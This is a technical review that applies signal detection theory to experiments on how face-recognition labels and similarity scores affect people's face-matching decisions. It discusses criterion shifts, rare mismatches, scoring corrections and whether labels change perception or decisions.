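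A simpler explanation is that the groups differed from the start. On the first test, before anybody had seen a label, c was already 0.12 lower in the group that later saw unreliable labels than in the unaided group, which is about half of the later difference. Between the two tests, c fell by 0.19 in the group with unreliable labels and by 0.06 in the unaided group, so on this comparison the labels can account for a fall of at most 0.13. If people's scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error on that figure would be about 0.20 either way. Ng's own comparison of the two tests in the group with unreliable labels also just missed significance (p = 0.056).

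Something about working with an aid could still have made people more willing to answer "same". The groups with labels also rated their trust in the system after every pair, which the unaided group did not. But c fell nearly as much with perfect labels as with unreliable ones, so there is little reason to attribute the drop to incorrect labels.

Such labels may still affect performance. In an earlier pilot study with the same 40 pairs, Ng found that labels that were always right raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.71 to 0.83, although only 11 people saw them. Other aids in the pilot made only one kind of error, either labelling match pairs "different" or labelling mismatch pairs "same". These errors should move the overall c, but Ng reported only the area under the curve for these groups.

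## Mueller and colleagues, 2024, and Kokje and colleagues, 2026: when mismatches are rare

Most of the experiments described so far used equal numbers of match and mismatch pairs. But at a border, nearly every traveller is the passport's rightful holder, so an officer has good reason to lean towards "same" before any label appears. This lean and the effect of a label both show up in c, so researchers who use few mismatch pairs have to separate the two.

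### The best criterion at 10% mismatches

Let m be the share of mismatch pairs. Before the viewer looks at a pair, the odds that it matches are (1 − m) to m. These take the place of the label's odds, p to 1 − p, in the earlier formula for following a label. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best criterion is therefore

c* = −ln[(1 − m)/m] / d′

With equal numbers of match and mismatch pairs, c* is 0. When 10% of pairs are mismatches, the odds of a match are 9 to 1, so c* for Emil, whose d′ is 1.6, is −(ln 9)/1.6, or −1.37. With that criterion, he would accept 98.5% of match pairs but catch only 28% of mismatch pairs. He would judge 91.5% of all pairs correctly, compared with 79% if he kept his criterion at 0 and 90% if he answered "same" every time.

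A border service wouldn't want an officer who misses 72% of impostors, so it must consider accepting an impostor worse than turning away a rightful holder. If it is k times as bad, the odds in the formula must be divided by k. When k is 9 and 10% of pairs are mismatches, the best criterion is 0 again.

A label moves the cut-off from the position set by prevalence. If both errors are equally bad and the algorithm is 93% accurate, Emil's best criterion is −2.99 after "same" and +0.24 after "different". These are still 2δ* apart, and their average is −1.37, the value for prevalence alone. After "different", Emil should be only slightly suspicious, because 40% of the "different" labels are now given to match pairs.

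Real answers can be broken down in the same way. If b is the criterion without the label's effect and δ is how far each label moves it, then c is b − δ on pairs labelled "same" and b + δ on pairs labelled "different". Subtracting the first from the second gives 2δ, the criterion shift, and averaging them gives b. This requires each label to appear on both matching and mismatching pairs, and pairs with the two labels to be mixed together. If people follow one label more than the other, the imbalance shifts the estimate of b.

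### What else goes into b

People differ in where they put their criterion, even without labels. Baker, Mondloch and colleagues, in *A criterion-placement theory of face matching*, analysed the answers of 249 people in one experiment and 299 in another, each of whom took two face-matching tests. The standard deviation of c was between 0.43 and 0.48 on every test. Some of this variation is due to chance, but on the longest test, with 60 pairs, the standard deviation without chance must have been about 0.4. Two people picked at random would typically differ by nearly 0.5, more than twice the criterion shift that Howard and colleagues found.

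These differences are fairly stable. People's c on one test correlated with their c on the other at 0.59 in the first experiment and 0.55 in the second. In the first experiment, it also correlated with their c a week later.

Baker and colleagues use this to explain the old puzzle of why people who do well on match pairs are not generally the ones who do well on mismatch pairs. The correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.05 to −0.42 in their tests, and some researchers have concluded that the two kinds of pair require separate abilities. In the *criterion-placement theory*, both depend on one ability, which is hidden by differences in people's cut-offs. When Baker and colleagues controlled for c, all the correlations became positive, ranging from 0.28 to 0.61.

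Part of that result follows from the definition of c, because if two people have the same c, the one with the higher hit rate must also have the lower false alarm rate. In a footnote, Baker and colleagues report a fairer check that takes c from a different session. The correlations were 0.18 and 0.12, and only the first was significant. They point out that measurement noise would weaken these correlations. Still, the evidence that c is a stable trait is stronger than the evidence for a single ability.

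Stable differences in c between people cancel out when the same people see both labels, but not when an experiment compares separate groups. With 55 people in each group and a standard deviation of 0.45, average c could differ between the groups by up to about 0.17 by chance.

Baker and colleagues cite work by Stabile and colleagues (2024) in which people who were worse at matching faces adopted more extreme criteria when match pairs outnumbered mismatch pairs. The formula also gives a more extreme c* when sensitivity is lower. With 10% mismatches, c* is −2.75 for a d′ of 0.8 and −0.92 for a d′ of 2.4.

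The cut-off can also drift during a session, as it did in Carragher and Hancock's control groups. Fatigue is one possible cause. On how fatigue affects performance, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, cite a study of long face-matching tasks by Alenezi and colleagues (2015). When mismatches are rare, people may also be learning how rare they are. Showing the pairs in random order keeps drift out of the criterion shift, because early and late pairs are then equally likely to carry either label. In the probit regression, adding the trial number estimates the drift, and adding the trial number multiplied by L, the label variable, estimates whether people follow labels more as the session goes on.

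### Do rare mismatches make people less accurate?

Research on rare targets began with baggage screening. According to *Low prevalence match and mismatch detection in simultaneous face matching*, Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that when targets were rare, people missed more of them but raised fewer false alarms, which suggests a shift in criterion. Papesh and Goldinger (2014) reported a similar rise in misses with faces. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* reports that Papesh and Goldinger's participants missed 25% of mismatch pairs when half the pairs were mismatches and nearly 50% when only one in ten was.

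Two other studies, by Bindemann and colleagues (2010) and by Baker and Bindemann (2025), found no significant effect of mismatch frequency on performance. As a possible explanation, Kokje and colleagues note that Papesh and Goldinger told people after each answer whether it was correct, while participants in the other two studies got no such feedback. Feedback could matter because it lets people learn quickly that "same" is nearly always right, as probably happened in Fysh and Bindemann's third experiment.

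The disagreement may also be partly about what to count as accuracy, since a researcher could report the miss rate, d′ or the overall percentage correct. Suppose someone is right on 75% of match pairs and 75% of mismatch pairs, then lowers c by 0.67 because mismatches have become rare. They now miss half of the mismatch pairs, as in Papesh and Goldinger's study, but accept 91% of the match pairs. Their miss rate has doubled and d′ hasn't changed, but with one mismatch in ten pairs, their overall score has risen from 75% to 87%.

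There is less dispute about the criterion. Papesh and Goldinger, Baker and Bindemann, and Stabile and colleagues all found that people leaned further towards "same" when mismatches were rare. Whether d′ also falls is less clear. It could fall if people stop looking for differences too early. Papesh and Goldinger's participants did answer faster on mismatch pairs when they were wrong than when they were right, but a lenient criterion alone might produce the same pattern.

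### Mueller and colleagues: labels or similarity scores

Melina Mueller and colleagues wanted conditions closer to those at a border. For two experiments, they recruited 110 Londoners online and showed them 160 pairs of male faces chosen to reflect the city's ethnic mix. Only 16 pairs were mismatches, and participants knew to expect around 10%.

The output came from a real algorithm, which was right on all 160 pairs. Mueller and colleagues told participants that the algorithm had been over 99.9% accurate on earlier pairs. Participants rated each pair from 1 ("definitely different") to 6 ("definitely same"), first without the output and then with it. In Experiment 1a (54 people), the output was a similarity score between 0 and 1, with a match threshold of 0.5. In Experiment 1b (56 people), it was only a label.

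Counting ratings of 4 or more as "same", Mueller and colleagues obtained these results for d′ and c:

| Comparison | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| With output and without | Higher with output (p < 0.001) | Different (p < 0.001) |
| Labels and scores | No clear difference (p = 0.75) | Lower with labels (p = 0.003) |
| Did the effect of output depend on its form? | No clear sign (p = 0.35) | No clear sign (p = 0.25) |

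Both forms of output helped about equally, and nobody reached the 100% accuracy that copying it would have given. On average, people leaned towards "same" (negative c) in both experiments, but those who saw labels leaned further.

These answers cannot be sorted by label. Because the algorithm made no mistakes, every match pair had the output for "same" and every mismatch pair the output for "different", so neither output has both a hit rate and a false alarm rate. The unaided answers to the same pairs make up for this to some extent. If output only moves the cut-off, the rise in z(H) from the first rating to the second is the distance it moved after "same", and the fall in z(F) is the distance it moved after "different". The gain in d′ is the sum of the two distances. Since the gains were similar, people seem to have moved their cut-offs about equally far for scores and for labels. (Some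 of the gain could come from looking at each pair twice, which no control group did.)

The change in c between the first and second ratings is half the difference between the two distances, so it would normally mean that people followed one output further than the other. Here, however, the correction for perfect scores also shifts c. Mueller and colleagues used the 1/(2N) rule, with 144 match pairs and 16 mismatch pairs. Someone who caught every mismatch and got only one match pair wrong would have a c of −0.30, and a flawless participant would have a c of −0.42 despite having no bias towards either response. The closer people come to a perfect score, the more the rule pulls c towards these values, so it affects ratings made with the output more than ratings made without it. The comparison between labels and scores is safer, because d′ was nearly the same in both experiments.

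### Where the extra lean came from

The difference between labels and scores was already present in the unaided ratings, at 0.6 standard deviations (p = 0.002). If people varied as much as those tested by Baker and colleagues, that is a difference in c of nearly 0.3. Participants had not yet seen the label on the pair they were rating, so that label cannot have caused the difference, which is therefore part of b.

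Mueller and colleagues think that people learned the lean from the long run of "match" labels. They suggest that people who saw scores leaned less because they could tell that some matches were doubtful. Splitting the unaided ratings into quarters gives some support for this. With labels, c fell quickly and then levelled off, while with scores it fell more gradually. But the gap was already there in the first 40 pairs, so either people learned very fast or the two samples differed from the start. The samples may have differed because the experiments were run one after the other, without randomly assigning people to them. Each quarter also had only about four mismatch pairs per person, so the estimates of c are rough.

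In a third experiment, another 111 Londoners rated the similarity of all the pairs and then matched them, without hearing of any algorithm. Their c was 0.36 standard deviations lower than the unaided c of people who saw scores, a significant difference. It was 0.17 standard deviations higher than the unaided c of people who saw labels, but this difference was not significant. The clearest finding is therefore that scores reduced the lean towards "same". Labels may have added little to the lean that rare mismatches produce on their own, although the paper's full title says that automated face recognition "can bias users".

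Mueller and colleagues recommend always giving users the similarity score. Whether the weaker lean towards "same" is an advantage depends on how serious each kind of error is. When 10% of pairs are mismatches, a strong lean towards "same" is best for someone who only wants to be right as often as possible. For a border service that most needs to catch impostors, c should be closer to 0, and showing scores helps by weakening the lean.

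The ratings give a second reason to prefer scores to labels. Mueller and colleagues measured each change in rating as a share of the largest change possible in that direction, so a move from 4 to 5 counts as one half and a move from 5 to 6 counts as 1. With scores, these changes were larger for pairs far from the threshold. The correlation between change and score was 0.68 for match pairs and 0.63 for mismatch pairs. With labels, both correlations were close to zero, so people's confidence rose as much for pairs near the threshold as for pairs far from it. In the model, people with scores varied δ from pair to pair, as they should, but this didn't raise their d′. A perfect algorithm leaves little room for such a gain, because it gives no wrong verdicts for people to doubt.

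General trust in AI did not predict how much people with labels improved. The correlation was −0.04, with an interval from about −0.30 to 0.22 for 56 people. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* had earlier reported a correlation of 0.32 for trusting the system over oneself, but the two studies used different questions about trust.

### Kokje and colleagues: what people hear about accuracy

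Kokje and colleagues used Facenet, a freely available face recognition model that was right on 92.9% of their pairs. The pairs came from the Glasgow database and a database of Arab faces. The photographs in each match pair were taken minutes apart, so the task was fairly easy.

In their first experiment, 94 participants judged four blocks of 48 pairs. One block had no labels. The other three had labels from the same algorithm, but the screen gave its accuracy as 95% in one block, 70% in another and unknown in the third. Labels raised the odds of a correct answer by 34% when the stated accuracy was 95%, by 19% when it was 70% and by 36% when it was unknown. The gain at 70% was not quite significant (p = 0.056), and the three gains did not differ significantly.

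Each block had only three or four wrongly labelled pairs. Participants were about 19 percentage points less accurate on these pairs, and Kokje and colleagues report higher sensitivity on the correctly labelled ones. Because this comparison sorts pairs by whether the label was correct, a criterion shift alone could produce the difference in sensitivity. The wrongly labelled pairs may also have been harder for people, since a real algorithm had failed on them.

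A small number of mislabelled pairs can produce the same difference even when nobody follows the labels. In one block of the second experiment, the algorithm correctly labelled 19 match and 18 mismatch pairs and mislabelled one match and two mismatch pairs. If d′ is calculated for that block alone with the 1/(2N) rule, a participant who ignores the labels and gets all 40 pairs right has a d′ of 3.85 on the correctly labelled pairs and 0.67 on the mislabelled pairs. The log-linear rule gives 3.90 and 1.64.

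The regression results don't need the corrections and are more informative about the labels' effect. On the z scale, the gap in accuracy between rightly and wrongly labelled pairs is the criterion shift plus any difference in difficulty. Kokje and colleagues used logistic regression, which gives results in log-odds, and dividing these by about 1.7 converts them to z units. The gap is then 1.2 for a stated accuracy of 95%, 0.8 for 70% and 0.9 for unknown accuracy.

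The blocks of pairs rotated between conditions, so the same mistakes appeared with every stated accuracy, and differences in difficulty cancel out in comparisons between conditions. People told that the algorithm was 95% accurate shifted their criterion by about 0.33 more than people told 70%, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.60. They therefore took some notice of the stated accuracy, but far less than they should have if they believed it. The formula gives a difference of 1.5 at a d′ of about 2.8, the typical participant's unaided level.

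The size of the shift is harder to determine, because difficulty doesn't cancel there. But the block without labels provides a baseline, since some participants judged pairs there that carried wrong labels for others. Their accuracy on those pairs would show how much of the 19-point gap is due to difficulty.

### Half, a tenth and a twentieth

The second experiment varied the share of mismatches. Seventy-eight participants judged three blocks of 40 pairs, with 50%, 10% and 5% mismatches, in varying order. They did not know these shares or the algorithm's accuracy. Three labels in each block were wrong.

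Kokje and colleagues found no significant effect of mismatch frequency on performance. People leaned considerably towards answering "same" in the blocks with 10% and 5% mismatches, and hardly at all in the block with 50%. The researchers concluded that a low share of mismatches biases people's answers without making them less accurate.

The table shows their regression results alongside the effect of the 1/(2N) rule. The percentages are for a typical participant and a typical pair, and the fifth column gives the c they imply. The last column gives the c, under this rule, of someone who gets every pair in the block right.

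| Mismatches | Mismatch pairs (wrongly labelled "same") | Match pairs correct | Mismatch pairs correct | Implied c | c for a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 (2) | 94% | 87% | −0.22 | 0 |
| 10% | 4 (1) | 94% | 64% | −0.61 | −0.53 |
| 5% | 2 (1) | 92% | 87% | −0.14 | −0.77 |

A participant who made no mistakes and had no bias would thus seem to lean strongly towards "same" in both blocks with few mismatches (the log-linear rule gives −0.46 and −0.63). Near-perfect scores were common. In the 5% block, 29 of the 78 participants beat the algorithm by making at most two errors in 40 pairs. If c was calculated for each person, much of the reported lean could be an artefact of the correction. The regression, which needs no correction, gives no sign of a stronger lean at 5% than at 50%.

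Prevalence may still have had an effect. In the 10% block, people did much worse on mismatch pairs, and the difference from the 50% block just missed significance (p = 0.053). For the 5% block, the interval for the same comparison ranges from odds four times worse to odds eight times better. Everyone saw the same four mismatch pairs in the 10% block and the same two in the 5% block, so a single pair of lookalikes could change the result. Kokje and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rotate the pairs in this experiment.

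The labels also became less reliable on mismatch pairs as these became rarer. The algorithm called 10% of the mismatch pairs "same" in the first block, 25% in the second and 50% in the third, although its overall accuracy was the same in each. Even participants who followed the labels equally in all three blocks would therefore have missed a larger share of the mismatches as these became rarer. A cleaner test would keep the algorithm's error rate on mismatch pairs constant, which requires many more than two such pairs. If 5% of pairs are mismatches, a test with 20 mismatch pairs needs 400 pairs in total, and drift becomes a bigger concern in a test that long.

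### Adding a similarity rating to the label

Mueller and colleagues showed participants either a score or a label. In Kokje and colleagues' third experiment, 75 participants saw a label on every pair and, in two of the four blocks, a similarity percentage as well. Participants answered on a six-point scale. Each condition had 80 pairs, and the label was wrong for three match pairs and three mismatch pairs.

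Accuracy was about one percentage point higher with the percentages, because people more often followed an algorithm that was usually right. Kokje and colleagues suggest that people may have become better at discriminating the faces, since sensitivity was also higher on correctly labelled pairs, but the regression points to greater reliance on the labels. The percentages multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.36 when the label was right and by 0.73 when it was wrong. These effects are equal and opposite, as expected when people follow labels more and discriminate no better. In z units, the criterion shift grew by about 0.36 (interval 0.12 to 0.58), while the change in d′ was almost exactly zero, give or take about 0.25.

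People who saw the percentages were also more likely to choose "definitely". They could have used the percentages as a warning of mistakes, since most of the wrongly labelled pairs had values close to the algorithm's threshold, but accuracy on those pairs was no better than with labels alone. The scale may have made the percentages harder to use. Kokje and colleagues subtracted Facenet's measure of distance from 1, which puts the threshold at 60%, so a pair could be 55% similar and still be labelled "mismatch". Mueller and colleagues had rescaled their scores to put the threshold at 0.5, and explained it to participants.

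Kokje and colleagues suggest that a score on its own makes people weigh the evidence, whereas a score beside a label makes them more confident in the label. That fits both sets of results, but the procedures also differed in when the advice appeared, which may matter in itself. Mueller and colleagues' participants had already rated each pair when they saw the score, while Kokje and colleagues' participants saw the label and the percentage from the start. Kokje (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, compared advice shown together with the faces and advice shown separately, and concluded that neither arrangement is best in every context.

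## Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025: whether a label changes seeing or deciding

When the label "same" makes people answer "same" more often, the faces may look more alike to them, or the faces may look as they did before and people may need less likeness to answer "same". Both explanations predict exactly the same hits and false alarms.

To see why, take a viewer whose cut-off is at k, with the two curves peaking at d′/2 and −d′/2 as before. Suppose first that the label adds s to the felt similarity of every pair, and then that it lowers the cut-off by s instead:

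Faces look more alike: z(H) = (d′/2 + s) − k  and  z(F) = (−d′/2 + s) − k

Cut-off is lower: z(H) = d′/2 − (k − s)  and  z(F) = −d′/2 − (k − s)

Without the brackets, the two lines are identical. In both cases d′ stays the same and c equals k − s. After the label "same", Emil had a hit rate of 0.903 and a false alarm rate of 0.382. These rates would result if he had lowered his cut-off by half a standard deviation, or if every pair now looked half a standard deviation more alike to him. Testing more pairs or using a rating scale wouldn't distinguish these explanations, because moving both curves to the right has the same effect as moving every cut-off to the left. Howard and colleagues could therefore describe their result as a change in perceived similarity in one place and a bias in decision making in another, since their data are consistent with both.

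### A visual illusion that changes c

Witt, Taylor and colleagues (2015), in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, argue against the common assumption that an effect on d′ is perceptual and an effect on c is a matter of decision. Their example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer with outward-pointing tails at its ends than with inward-pointing ones. In their diagrams, an observer sorts lines of 5 and 7 cm into "short" and "long" with a cut-off at 6 cm. Outward tails make both lines look 0.8 cm longer, and inward tails make both look 0.8 cm shorter. The observer's impressions have a standard deviation of 1.2 cm, so d′ is 1.67 with either kind of tail, while c is −0.67 with outward tails and +0.67 with inward ones (negative meaning a lean towards "long"). Someone who saw only these numbers would conclude that the illusion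 affects only decisions, even though it changes how long the lines look.

Witt and colleagues also give an example from real data. When a single flash of light comes with two beeps, people often report two flashes, and several kinds of evidence suggest that they really see two. From published accuracy scores, Witt and colleagues calculated a d′ of about 0.83 with one beep and 0.73 with two. With the formula for c used here, their criterion values become 0.62 and −1.04, so this illusion, too, appears almost entirely in c.

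The argument applies only to perceptual effects that move both curves equally, and some effects don't. If outward tails made each line look 13% longer and inward tails made it look 13% shorter, the long line would change more than the short one, and d′ would be 1.88 with outward tails and 1.45 with inward ones. A label might likewise make lookalikes seem more alike but have no effect on two people who look very different. An unchanged d′ is evidence against a large uneven effect, but not against an even one.

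Witt and colleagues make an exception for experiments in which one kind of trial contains no stimulus. A perceptual bias then moves only the signal curve, and they say this changes d′ but not c. That is not quite right for c as defined here, which also changes when only one curve moves, as with the older photographs in White and colleagues' tests. The exception doesn't apply to face matching anyway, because match and mismatch pairs both show two faces.

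### Methods for telling the two apart

Later work has mostly accepted the argument and looked for further evidence outside signal detection theory. *Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation* points out that both sensory and decision-making changes occur. Neural recordings show that long exposure to a stimulus can shift the sensory response, and telling people to guess one way when unsure produces the same kind of shift in their answers.

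The most direct method is to ask people to show what they saw. Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2023), in *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience*, showed people a line and only then told them whether to judge it as shorter or longer than a reference line or to reproduce its length. They biased people in three ways: with the Müller-Lyer illusion, by making one kind of line more common, and by punishing one kind of error more heavily. The table gives the size of each effect in standard deviations:

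| Source of bias | Effect on decisions | Effect on reproduced length |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion | 0.67 | 1.29 |
| One kind of line more common | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Unequal punishment | 1.08 | −0.12 |

All three kinds of bias changed people's decisions, but only the illusion changed the lengths they reproduced. A face-matching label resembles the second kind because it changes the odds that a pair matches, so a change in decisions is the more likely explanation for labels too. But the analogy is loose, since a label makes a claim about one particular pair, and the similarity of two faces is a much vaguer impression than the length of a line. It is also unclear how anyone would reproduce that impression. A similarity rating wouldn't work, because the viewer has to decide which number to give, and a label could affect that decision too.

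Response times can also help distinguish a change in seeing from a change in deciding. In drift-diffusion models, evidence builds up from a starting point until it reaches one of two boundaries, each of which triggers an answer. A bias in the starting point mainly affects quick answers, whereas a bias in the evidence affects quick and slow answers alike. Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues found that frequency and punishment mainly affected quick answers, whereas the illusion affected both. But frequency and punishment also affected the model's parameter for biased evidence, so the team concluded that response times alone cannot distinguish the two kinds of change.

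A third method reverses the question. Linares, Aguilar-Lleyda and López-Moliner (2019), in *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making*, had people make the same discrimination under two instructions that linked what they saw to their answers differently. *The length of a piece of string* adapts this to lines, some of them segmented. Participants say which of two lines is larger in one condition and which is smaller in the other. If segmented lines look longer, people will tend to choose them as the larger and avoid them as the smaller. If people just pick the intact line when unsure, they will do so under both instructions.

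This works for a habit of choosing one alternative, but it would be much less useful for labels. Someone who decides to trust the label "same" will answer "yes" to "Is this the same person?" and "no" to "Are these different people?", and so will someone who sees the faces as more alike.

The remaining method is to change when the information arrives. A cue that comes after the stimulus has gone can't affect how people look at it. In *Stimulus expectation alters decision criterion but not sensory signal*, cues changed c more when they came after the striped patches than when they came before, but their effect on d′ did not differ with timing. Hua, Hancock and Carragher used a similar order of events with faces, although they were mainly interested in time pressure.

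### A label that arrives after the faces have gone

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, 129 people in the United States judged 78 difficult pairs of faces online. Each pair disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants then answered "same" or "different" and said whether they were guessing, probably right or definitely right. Next, they saw their own answer and the system's label, and gave a final answer without seeing the faces again. Neither answer had a time limit, so the time pressure applied only to viewing.

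The simulated system was right on 72 of the 78 pairs, or 92.3%, and participants knew this figure. As in Carragher and Hancock's earlier experiments, the wrong labels were on the pairs closest to a real algorithm's threshold. Each viewing time had one wrongly labelled match pair and one wrongly labelled mismatch pair.

| Viewing time | First answers correct | Final answers correct | Gain in points | Answers changed |
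|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 14.8 | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 13.8 | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 12.2 | 14.8% |
| All | 65.3% | 78.9% | 13.6 | 16.5% |

(The first answers for each viewing time follow from the published final accuracy and the published average of first and final accuracy.)

The area under the ROC curve also rose at every viewing time, most of all after the shortest look. The faces weren't shown again, so a better view of them can't explain the rise. Like a rise in pooled d′, it reflects the system's accuracy. A rise from 65.3% to 78.9% correct would double an unbiased viewer's apparent d′, from about 0.8 to 1.6.

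### What the order of events rules out

The label appeared after people had finished looking at the faces, so it could not have drawn their eyes away, prompted them to look again, or made them stop searching early. They still changed about one answer in six, almost always towards the label. (If every change had been towards the label, accuracy would have risen by 13.7 points, almost exactly the rise that Hua and colleagues found.) Labels can therefore have a large effect without changing how people look at the faces, so explaining why people follow them does not require Fysh and Bindemann's suggestion that labels compete with faces for attention.

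The label could still change how people remember the faces. Someone who has just read "same" may recall the two noses as more alike than they had seemed. Both curves of remembered similarity would then move, and c would change as if the cut-off had moved. Witt and colleagues include memory among the sources of bias that c can't distinguish. So although the design separates viewing from what happens afterwards, it can't show whether the label affected memory or the decision.

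It also doesn't show that a label has no effect on viewing when it is on the screen with the faces, as it was in most of the earlier experiments. On pairs with correct labels, accuracy rose from about 67% to 83%, which corresponds to moving the cut-off by about 0.5. The estimates for Carragher and Hancock's participants, who saw faces and accurate labels together, were between 0.33 and 0.48. A label that was in view from the start therefore doesn't seem to have had a larger effect. But the faces, participants and procedure were different. People might have been reluctant to change an answer they had already given, and being asked again might have encouraged them to change it. A proper test would show the same pairs with the label before, during or after viewing.

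### How often people gave way

Hua and colleagues report how often people changed their answer to agree with the label, depending on how confident they had been. These rates are shares of all trials, including those on which the person already agreed with the label, so they understate how often people switched when they disagreed with it.

For example, people described 2,586 of their first answers as guesses and changed 777 of them, or 30%. But 57.1% of the guesses were correct, which leaves about 1,109 wrong ones. Since nearly all the labels were right, roughly the same number of guesses disagreed with the label. People therefore changed their answer in about 70% of disagreements.

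| Confidence in first answer | Changed, right label | Changed, wrong label | Approximate share of disagreements in which people gave way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 30% | 33% | 70% |
| Probably | 16% | 15% | 43% |
| Definitely | 7% | 7% | 25% |

People gave up about a quarter of their "definitely" answers when the system disagreed, though the published rates make such answers look almost unaffected by the label.

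Whether people followed right or wrong labels more often also depends on the denominator. Across all trials, they changed 16% of their answers when the label was right and 18% when it was wrong. Across only the trials where their first answer disagreed with the label, they changed about half of their answers when the label was right and about 40% when it was wrong. The rate is higher for right labels partly because an answer that disagrees with a right label is wrong, and people were less confident in their wrong answers.

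On the wrongly labelled pairs, accuracy fell significantly after the label appeared, by 44% of its initial level after 2 seconds of viewing, 45% after 5 and 31% after 10. These figures and the number of changed answers imply that people were right on about 45% of these pairs at first and 27% at the end. Most of the wrong final answers had therefore been wrong before anyone saw a label, although Hua and colleagues emphasise that people failed to correct the system's errors. The pairs were hard, and a supervisor who judged them without the label would have missed more than half of those errors.

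### Does time pressure make people rely more on the label?

People changed significantly more answers after viewing the faces for 2 seconds than for 10, and their accuracy improved significantly more. Hua and colleagues conclude that time pressure increased reliance on the system, but note that people had more wrong answers to change after the shorter viewing.

That accounts for much of the difference. If the share of wrong first answers is used as a proxy for the share of disagreements, people followed the label in about 48% of disagreements after 2 seconds, 49% after 5 and 46% after 10. Moving the cut-off by the same amount at every viewing time would also produce larger gains after a shorter look, because more pairs then lie close to the cut-off. A movement of 0.5 should raise accuracy by 14.0 points after 2 seconds, 13.3 after 5 and 12.8 after 10. The observed gains differ by 2.6 points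 between the shortest and longest viewing times, more than the predicted 1.2. But the published test statistic implies a margin of error of about 1.6 points on the observed difference, so people may have followed the label equally at all three viewing times.

Hua and colleagues had first run the study with the short version of a revised Glasgow test. The results went in the expected direction but weren't significant, so they give no stronger support. The researchers suspect the test was too easy to leave much room for improvement.

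Wrong labels did not reduce accuracy significantly more under time pressure either (p = 0.29), though each person saw only two wrong labels at each viewing time.

### What the confidence ratings suggest about strategy

The share of disagreements in which people gave way is more useful for testing whether people move a cut-off or copy the label on random trials. Random copying would produce the same share at every level of confidence, so the drop from 70% to 25% is strong evidence against it. A fixed movement of the cut-off would produce too steep a drop. With a movement of 0.5, a typical viewer would reverse all guesses that disagreed with the label, some of the "probably" answers and none of the "definitely" ones.

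The pattern lies between the two. Some people may follow labels much more than others, or use "definitely" more freely, and averaging over them would make a sharp boundary look gradual. The memory of a pair may also fade or change between the two answers. The pattern would also fit a mixture of moving the cut-off and occasionally deferring to the system, which is the explanation Tikhomirov and colleagues favoured for a different task.

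### An analysis that the open data would allow

Hua and colleagues published their data but did not analyse the answers by label. Doing so would provide an unaided baseline from the same people on the same pairs, which most of the earlier experiments lack. Participants' first answers, sorted by the label each pair was about to receive, show how alike the pairs looked before the label could have any effect. The change from first to final answers then controls for the tendency of the same pairs to be difficult for both people and algorithms.

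The system labelled 36 match pairs and 3 mismatch pairs "same", and 36 mismatch pairs and 3 match pairs "different". For each label, one would calculate z(H) and z(F) from the first answers and again from the final ones. If the label only moved the cut-off, or changed how alike all remembered pairs seemed by the same amount, z(H) and z(F) should rise equally after "same" and fall equally after "different". If people sometimes copied the label without using their memory of the faces, d′ within each label should also fall. The analysis would also show whether people followed "same" more readily than "different", which a border service would want to know.

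The weak point is that only three pairs of faces were wrongly labelled "same". The false alarm rate for that label would come from 387 answers about these pairs, enough to keep the sampling error in z(F) below 0.1. But with only three pairs, even a probit regression that included effects for pairs could hardly estimate how much such pairs vary. Repeating the experiment with a less accurate system, or with many more pairs, would make the result apply to other faces.
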